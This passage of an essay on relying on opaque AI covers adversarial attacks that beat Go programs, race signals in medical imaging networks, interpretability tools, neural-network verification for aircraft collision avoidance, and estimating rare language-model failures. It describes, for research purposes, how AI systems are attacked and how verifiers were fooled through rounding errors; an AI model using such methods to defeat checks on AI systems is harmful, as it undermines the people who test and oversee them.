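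Tseng and colleagues define a standard called human robustness that doesn't depend on average results. A program fails it if an all-knowing observer could pick moments to hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill, who would deliberately and consistently do much better than the program. All the defended programs failed, since an amateur could avoid these losses virtually every time. But real overseers are not all-knowing. Anyone who overruled KataGo whenever they disagreed with it would make it play worse, because KataGo would be right in most positions. Now that people know about rings, an overseer could step in when one forms, but watching for rings would not have helped against the two-stone trick.

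The obvious objection is that the attack is artificial, because the attacker had a million games to practise against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can test a human champion this way, so nobody knows whether people have comparable weaknesses. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

But Pelrine needed only the game records, and once he had learned the trick, it worked on programs that the attacking program had never trained against. Such flaws therefore matter wherever somebody can gain by finding them. Mortgage applicants, for example, have good reason to find out what gets a loan approved and to tell each other. Tseng and colleagues add that it should be easy to build a robust program for Go, because an opponent can make only legal moves and the programs are so much better than people.

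The objection is more convincing where nobody is looking for weaknesses. Passengers on a railway platform do not choose their clothes to fool a crowd detector, so the attacker's 97 percent win rate does not measure how often such a detector would fail. Changing conditions can still expose a hidden flaw, as light summer clothes did on Hankins's platform, but we can find out how often this happens only by studying systems in ordinary use.

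## Medical image models that see what radiologists cannot

Hospitals are a good place to study software's hidden flaws in ordinary use, because patients are not trying to fool it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard image networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray or a scan. No expert can do this or fully explain how the networks do it, and most radiologists had assumed that it was almost impossible.

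Race here means patients' self-reported race, which Gichoya and colleagues treat as a social rather than biological category. This makes the result harder to explain, because no one would expect to find signs of it in a particular organ or tissue.

### Race from a chest X-ray

The main experiments used about 680,000 chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' race from one hospital's images, then tested them on other patients from that hospital and on images from the other two. They measured success by the AUC, which for Black patients is the chance that a network scores a random image of a Black patient higher than a random image of someone else. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1. The networks' AUCs were between 0.94 and 0.99 at the hospital they had trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98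 at the others. Networks for other body parts also did well, with AUCs of 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

Yang, Liu and colleagues later asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, to identify patients' race from 480 X-rays (*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, 2025). The radiologists did barely better than guessing.

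An obvious explanation is that the networks detect something else that differs between the groups, such as build or illness. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by predicting race from those facts without the image:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
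| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The table alone doesn't rule out build as an explanation, because an X-ray shows much more about a body than one number does. But the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes. They scored about 0.94 on X-rays with no sign of disease, and at least 0.94 after the researchers removed the brightest areas, which are mostly bone. The AUC was only 0.75, however, when the researchers trained a network on images in which each disease was equally common in every group. Disease may therefore contribute to the predictions, or the balanced set may have been too small to learn from.

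Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks still worked after heavy filtering of either kind, including on high-pass filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Images of 160 by 160 pixels gave an AUC above 0.95, and the networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels, which are sixteen grey squares. Blurring and noise reduced performance more, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy ones.

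The signal was not confined to one part of the image either. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible for the result.

### Bodies, machines and hospital routines

Other researchers have looked for the racial signal in how hospitals make images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks could predict age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less well, and their performance did not carry over there. The study attributes what success they had to confounders, which are other characteristics more common in one racial group than another. Heart ultrasound may contain less information about race than X-rays do.

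The patient's position is another possible source of the racial signal. Technicians usually X-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, so the view partly depends on how ill someone is. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes such recording settings as major contributors and cites evidence that a network can predict race from a count of how many pixels have each brightness level. This count contains no shapes, so at least part of the signal does not depend on anatomy that a radiologist could outline.

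In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort X-rays by race, then had an AI system describe how the images the network confidently classified as White differed from those it confidently classified as Asian. The descriptions mostly concerned medical devices, such as where a breathing tube ended, and whether the lungs looked normal. Shen and colleagues conclude that factors other than biology largely drive the prediction of race, which goes further than their evidence allows. The AI system describes images in the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it is unlikely to find a signal that radiologists can't see. It also compares groups of images without testing which differences the network used. Breathing tubes cannot explain an AUC of 0.94 for predicting race from X-rays with no sign of disease, or why race can be predicted from most ninths of the picture on their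 own.

Something about the machines or the hospitals' routines probably contributes, but the networks also worked at hospitals they had not trained on, so they cannot be relying only on one hospital's routines. They could be relying on routines common to American hospitals, since all three collections are American.

### From recognising race to missing disease

The practical worry is that a network meant to find disease will use race as a shortcut. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that networks classified ill patients as healthy more often when the patients were Black, female or young. Yang and colleagues compared a more recent network with radiologists on 666 X-rays. It was about as accurate as the radiologists overall, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups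 than theirs did.

A network that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use race to diagnose. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease and then tried to predict race from its internal activity. The AUC for predicting race was 0.64, far below what Gichoya's networks achieved when race was their only task. At a second hospital, cropping the images to the lungs reduced this AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen also report that the underdiagnosis gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease between the groups.

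A gap between groups can also come from the threshold at which a network raises an alarm. Suppose a network gives four healthy patients in one group scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and two ill patients 50 and 60. It gives similar patients in another group 15 points more. Within each group, it ranks every ill patient above every healthy one. With an alarm threshold of 48, it raises no false alarms in the first group but one in the second, for the healthy patient who scores 55. Raising the threshold to 56 would prevent that false alarm, but the network would miss the ill patient in the first group who scores 50.

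Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another, though the tests could have missed modest differences. False alarms were another matter. They differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. (A healthy X-ray here is one without the condition that the model detects.)

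The same pattern appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the main network with one with random weights and trained only a simple final step. This suggests that the gaps don't require a sophisticated network that has learned to recognise race, and that something about the patients, images or labels may be enough. Even without understanding the network, a hospital that records race can compare false alarms and missed cases by group, and consider changing the threshold before retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether this would work.

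### Real information or an artefact

Some signals that people overlook are medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023) describes networks that predict smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks from photographs of the retina. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues developed a network that uses knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel. They found that it explained 43 percent of the difference in knee pain between racial groups, while radiologists' standard grades explained only 9 percent. The pain had a visible cause in the knee more often than those grades suggested.

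Other signals are useless outside the place where a network learned them. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that networks for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. If one hospital treats most of the COVID-19 patients, knowing that an image came from there helps a network predict the disease, but only until the network is used somewhere else.

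Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT gave these hidden signals a mathematical definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f(x) be any number calculated from the image x. The feature is useful if

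average of y · f(x) > 0

because its sign then tends to match the animal. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent has made the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose a feature is +0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog, but an invisible change can shift it by 0.3. It predicts perfectly on ordinary photographs, but an opponent can move a cat to −0.2 and a dog to +0.2, so that it is wrong every time.

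To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs of ten kinds of object and altered each one slightly so that a trained network put it in a different, randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these altered photographs got 63 percent right when tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so those in the pictures labelled "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

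Not every adversarial example works like this. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with altered images that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. The original experiment still shows that a pattern meaningless to people can be used to predict correctly on new images.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some such patterns may be artefacts, produced when a way of processing information interacts with the thing it measures, rather than discoveries about the world or mere errors. He compares them to lens flare, the streaks of light in a photograph taken towards the sun. The streaks are not objects in the scene, but someone who knows how a lens works can use them to infer where the sun is. Buckner concludes that discarding such patterns has drawbacks and that using them without understanding their origin is dangerous.

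The race signal could be an artefact of this kind. An X-ray machine adjusts its exposure to each patient's body and then processes the image, so small average differences between groups of patients might leave traces throughout the image. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain why the signal is everywhere and has no recognisable shape. Such a signal could be reliable for years and then disappear when the manufacturer updates the machine's software. To know whether a method that relies on it is sound, people would need to know what produces the signal, or at least whether it persists when the equipment changes.

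### Asthma and the risk of dying

People can also misuse a correct pattern that they understand. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for a standard statistical method. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data had found that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

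Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The rule correctly described outcomes under existing care, but using it to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They decided not to use the network, partly because it might contain other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

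Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They built a model that estimates risk by adding separate contributions from each fact about a patient, such as age or blood pressure, and from some pairs of facts. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph and change it. Trained on about 14,000 patients, the model predicted deaths about as well as the less readable methods they compared it with. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

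This strongly supports Hankins's view that people need to understand a method before relying on it. Testing the neural network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. Hankins's platform detector failed when the seasons changed, whereas following the pneumonia network's advice would itself have changed the care that its predictions depended on. But to recognize the problem, doctors had to know what asthma does as well as read the rule. A misleading pattern in an unfamiliar blood measurement could have looked reasonable to them.

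### Testing a network for a concept

The 2019 Conscious Entities post that contains Hankins's argument was about Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain who was building tools to explain neural networks. Her best-known method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which she and her colleagues published in 2018. It measures how much a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes, matters to a network's decisions about a class, such as zebras:

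1. The user collects pictures that show stripes and random pictures for comparison.
2. A simple program finds the direction in one layer's activity, like those in the AlphaZero study, that best separates the two sets.
3. For each picture of a zebra, the program calculates whether a small step in the direction of "stripes" would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra".
4. The TCAV score is the number of zebra pictures for which the score would rise, divided by the number of zebra pictures. If it would rise for 80 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.
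5. The user repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the stripes, and rejects the result if the scores are no different.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the concepts with high scores were mostly signs that doctors use for that grade. However, the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV offered a possible explanation, because a pattern of bleeding that doctors associate with grade 2 also had a high score for grade 1. An eye specialist who saw the result wanted the network to give that sign less weight.

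Hankins suspected at first that no tool for explaining a network could work. If the tool were a deep network, people would not understand it either, and if people wrote it by hand, they would already have to understand the network it explains. TCAV avoids this dilemma because its steps are simple even when the network isn't. Conscious Entities accepts that such a tool can identify systems that are "definitely dodgy", but argues that it cannot show that a system is reliable. Hankins feared that lawmakers would require these tools everywhere and assume the problem was solved.

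He was right that TCAV cannot certify a network. It tests only the concepts somebody thinks of, so a network could pass every test and still rely on something else. But the user doesn't have to see the concept to test it. A researcher could use X-rays from Black patients as the examples and other patients' X-rays for comparison, and test whether the network's diagnosis is sensitive to the difference. The labels would be enough, even if no radiologist could tell the two sets apart. A high score would still be ambiguous, because the direction TCAV finds might partly represent age or the type of X-ray machine.

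Hankins also considered the opposite mistake, in which people reject a good method because they are not smart enough to understand it. He thought this would require very bad luck, since the method would have to look faulty in every case people examined. The knee X-rays suggest that it could happen more easily. A radiologist who judged the pain network by the standard grades might have rejected it for relying on features that those grades mostly leave out. The patients' own reports of pain showed that it was right. The eye specialist likewise had more evidence than an unfamiliar pattern, because the network was already making the mistakes that the pattern would explain. An odd concept score is a good reason to check a network's results, but not to reject the network if those results are good.

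### The surgeon who cannot explain

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used a question on Twitter to argue for relying on results. He described a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80 percent of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90 percent but cannot explain how it works, and asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

In the question, the cure rates are already known, but they are often the hardest thing to establish. An average can also hide a group that does worse. If the AI surgeon cured 95 percent of three quarters of its patients and 75 percent of the rest, its average would still be 90. Patients in the smaller group would be better off with the human surgeon if the human cured 80 percent of them too. Cure rates do have a great advantage over the pneumonia network's accuracy, because they measure what happens when people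 use the system. A trial that sent patients home on the network's advice would have revealed the problem with asthma, though possibly because patients died.

The ethicist Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine has always used treatments that doctors could not fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Many treatments that had a convincing explanation turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks that regulators should demand careful evidence that a system works for a particular purpose, and should not sacrifice accuracy to get an explanation. He adds that readable models can mislead people into treating a correlation as a cause. However, the comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a network's performance can change when a hospital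 buys a new scanner, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of when a doctor may believe an opaque system. They apply reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They suggest four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is such a process:

- tests of whether the program runs correctly and matches real data
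- checks that its results hold up when conditions or assumptions vary
- a history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts in the field

Like Hankins, they doubt that an explaining algorithm helps much if it needs explaining in turn. They also hold that a reliable diagnosis doesn't settle what a doctor should do, since that depends on what the patient wants.

Their standard is sensible, but a flawed system can appear to meet it. KataGo had a superb record, and experts trusted it for three years before anyone published the ring attack. The pneumonia network predicted deaths accurately, but doctors kept it out of use because of what they knew about asthma. So in practice, the fourth kind of evidence often depends on someone understanding at least part of what the system is doing.

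Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice that Hinton offered. She and the historian Joanna Radin describe a 2018 conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon and a much safer robot that could not explain itself. Nearly everyone chose the robot. Rudin and Radin ask why the robot could not be both safe and understandable. In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models built to be readable from the start, rather than add explanations to black boxes afterwards. An added explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about the other 10 percent, and one that always agreed could replace the black box.

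Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and previous illnesses. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. Caruana's pneumonia model supports this. Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by highlighting parts of the picture, such as a wing or a beak, that resemble parts of known examples. A radiologist could check a comparison like that if it concerned a visible shadow on the lung, but nobody could check one based on the race signal, because both patches would look unremarkable.

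The best current evidence on accuracy is a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which appeared in *Science* in October alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system works through a case by asking questions, ordering tests and having several AI agents debate the diagnosis. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) says it was right on 83 percent of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians were right 22 percent of the time without reference materials and 36 percent with them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes an earlier study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent.

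These differences are large, so insisting on an explanation means losing a lot of accuracy when only a less accurate system or person can give one. However, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. In a real hospital, specialists or teams, who were not part of the comparison, would also handle such difficult cases.

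A doctor can read the questions MAI-DxO asks and the tests it orders, so it is easier to check than a network that only outputs a diagnosis. But *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, the part of the system that nobody can read. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the study records how many patients the system fails, which ones, and how badly, it could provide the kind of evidence that Hinton took for granted in his question.

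## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and the limits of testing and proof

A study with a few hundred patients can show whether a diagnostic system is right 80 or 90 percent of the time. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be so rare that a study of that size would almost never observe one, so anyone who wants a neural network to steer an aircraft needs another kind of evidence. Much of the research on how to get that evidence has focused on a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft.

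ACAS Xu takes seven inputs. Five describe the drone and the other aircraft, called the intruder, as seen from above: the distance between them, the intruder's direction from the drone, its heading and the two speeds. The other two are the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the system's previous advice. The system has five possible outputs. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can carry on, and the other four advise a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

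### Replacing a table with networks

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table. A computer had filled in the table using dynamic programming, which resembles the backwards calculation of chess endgame tables. Chess tables are calculated from the exact rules of the game, but this one was calculated from a model of how aircraft are likely to move, so its advice is only as good as that model.

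The table scores the five outputs in each of 120 million situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. The computers already certified for aircraft could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. So they trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the scores. It chose different advice from the table in about 2 percent of situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions fell from 1.55 per 10,000 with the table to 1.27 with the network. The network may have done better because it moves smoothly between the listed situations, while the table treats every situation as the nearest one listed.

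The network took 50 times as long as the table to give its advice, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each for one combination of previous advice and time. At first these were worse than an updated version of the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. Maps of the scores showed that the networks had blurred a sharp jump in the table. Julian and colleagues moved the jump into a separate formula and corrected another mismatch in the training, which lowered the rate to 1.45. Over 10 million encounters, that is about 21 fewer near-collisions than with the table, a difference that could be due to chance.

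They found these faults by comparing the networks with the table, without working out what the weights did. But the table lists separate points, while real distances and speeds vary continuously. Almost every input in flight falls between those points, where a network might behave in ways that no comparison has revealed.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent confidence limit is the value of p for which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

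(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million clean trials.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for civil transport aircraft as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If each hour counts as a trial, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. If engineers changed the software during that time, they would have to start again or show that the change had done no harm.

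The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also calculated that, for someone with no other evidence, 1,000 hours without a failure implies an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the next billion.

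In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 for an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years for a single failure. Fixing bugs until the program was good enough would also take too long. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a program whose error rate had fallen steadily as its developers removed bugs. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

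Testing can be much faster when the system is a small network and the flights are simulated. At the speeds Julian and colleagues report, one computer could work out three billion hours of advice, at one decision a second, in about four years. Simulating the aircraft would take more time, but a large company could afford the computing. But the formula assumes that the future resembles the tests. A simulator would have to produce dangerous situations about as often as they occur in real flight, including kinds that occur once in a hundred million hours, and nobody has the data to check whether it does.

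Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, as KataGo's losses later illustrated. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Both 1993 papers also reject the hope that programs written by different teams would fail independently. Some inputs are hard for every team, so the programs tend to fail on the same ones, as the Go programs later did.

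### Checking every input in a region

A proof can cover inputs that have never been tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and searches the region for an input that produces that output. If there is none, the program can prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

It can do this because the networks are made of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If we knew which units were on (passing on a positive total) and which were off, the network would reduce to linear equations.

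Take a network with one input x and two units. Unit A passes on x, unit B passes on x − 1, and the output is A − 2B. Someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. There are four cases:

- If both units are off, the output is 0.
- If A is on and B is off, x is between 0 and 1. The output is x, so it is at most 1.
- If both are on, x is at least 1. The output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, so again it is at most 1.
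- A cannot be off while B is on, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1.

This proves the claim for every x. Now suppose the claim were that the output never exceeds 0.9. Someone who tested 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would see no output above 0.5 and might believe the claim. But the second case gives a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, which makes 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them as follows:

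1. It writes the network as equations in which each unit's total and its output are separate unknowns.
2. It uses the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities, to look for values that give the forbidden output. At this stage a unit's output may disagree with its total.
3. It corrects these disagreements one at a time, and keeps track of how high or low each total can go. If a total is always positive in the region, that unit is always on and needs no splitting.
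4. If it has tried to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. If all the disagreements disappear, the values describe a real input that gives the forbidden output. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such input exists.

After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the limits on the totals often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks:

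| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear" when a close intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 |
| Never "clear" when a close, slower intruder is straight ahead and flying away | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| "Strong right" for a close intruder on the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
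| "Clear" when the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| "Clear" for a very distant intruder, in another network | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |
| Score for "clear" stays within a limit when the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 109.6 for the 41 |
| "Clear" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23.0 |
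| No strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | Unfinished | |
| Only "clear" or "weak left" after "weak left", when far apart in height | 1 | False | 11.1 |

For the last property, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was wrong and differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining the network. They could prove the other properties without explaining why the networks give the advice they do. They had started from the view that people cannot reason about large networks by hand because such networks are incomprehensible to them.

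The proofs are exact, but some cover only a narrow range of situations. The one about an approaching intruder applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet a second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees a second is nearly useless in that time. The proof rules out a gross mistake, but it doesn't show that the network would have turned the drone in time. The proof about an intruder on the left covers a range of headings only about 0.3 degrees wide.

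### From correct advice to a safe flight

Reluplex used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and restored its equations when the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later exploited rounding errors to fool image networks on inputs that a verifier had declared safe. As one remedy, Katz and colleagues propose having the verifier output a proof that a separate program can check, much as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

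A larger gap is that each property concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision results from a series of decisions. The drone turns, the geometry changes, the network advises again, and the intruder may turn as well. Each piece of advice might look reasonable even if the series leads to a crash. Katz and colleagues left this problem to future work.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran worked backwards from collisions to find out whether the early prototype networks could steer a drone into one. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favoured the networks. They still found encounters that end in a collision. Five years earlier, researchers had proved most of the properties they set out to check, yet the networks were unsafe in the most important sense. Bak and Tran discovered this by checking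 a better property, and they did not have to understand the networks to do it.

### Larger networks and the regulators

Programs for verifying networks have become much faster. In VNN-COMP, a contest held every year since 2020, the ten ACAS Xu properties became a standard test, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The leading programs now settle nearly all of them, including ones that Reluplex couldn't finish. The contest has also included an image network with about 138 million weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the kind that KataGo uses.

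These sizes are a little misleading, because the properties proved are usually narrower for larger networks. A common one is local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to one particular input alters the answer. Katz and colleagues tested this at five sample points. At one of them, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's scaled inputs could alter the advice, but a change of up to 0.05 could. For an image network, such a proof covers only the chosen photographs and others almost identical to them. It doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't cover a new photograph of the same thing. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every network. The largest language models are much too large for any of these programs to handle.

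Aviation regulators have not made proof a general condition for using a network. They normally judge software by how its developers wrote and tested it, and for critical software they expect the code to be traceable to written requirements. Tracing doesn't work for a network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The one-in-a-billion figure would not be a substitute, since it excludes software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable.

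In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Developers have to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the network performs as well on new data. The American regulator's 2024 roadmap distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. Both approaches limit where a network may operate and what harm it can do, which is sensible when nobody can prove in general that it is safe.

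### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proof has advanced much further for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work used to be rare because it took experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

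The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible share of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

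The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are about ten times as long as the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody needs to read them, because a small program checks them, as with the Riemann proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that such checking makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models.

People do have to trust the description of the computer. Claude's theorems are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a crash could still happen on a processor that behaves differently from the model. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an x86 program from start to finish.

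More ambitious theorems require people to take more on trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that state the properties and model the processor. Stating the Riemann hypothesis took about twenty lines, on top of definitions that mathematicians had already examined.

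All this software is conventional code, so the proofs do not show that anyone can verify a learned method of similar size. Claude could presumably prove that the conventional software needed to run a learned method never crashes. That would establish that the program reliably delivers the network's advice, but not that the advice is good.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A language model can receive almost any text, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful reply. Researchers cannot prove that such a reply is impossible, so some have tried to estimate how rare it is, using far fewer tests than the 3/n rule would require.

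Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2024 with small language models of one to four layers. Instead of harmful replies, they used particular words that a model would almost never choose as the next word, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They measured the true frequencies by running the models on about four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

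In importance sampling, the tester chooses inputs that make the rare event more likely, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a certain phrase, and one in ten of those prompts makes the model fail. The true failure rate is one in a million, so 65,536 ordinary prompts would probably show no failures. If the tester puts the phrase into half of the prompts, about 3,277 prompts fail. The phrase is now 50,000 times as common as in real use, so the tester divides the number of failures by 50,000. That gives about 0.066 failures in 65,536 prompts, or one in a million.

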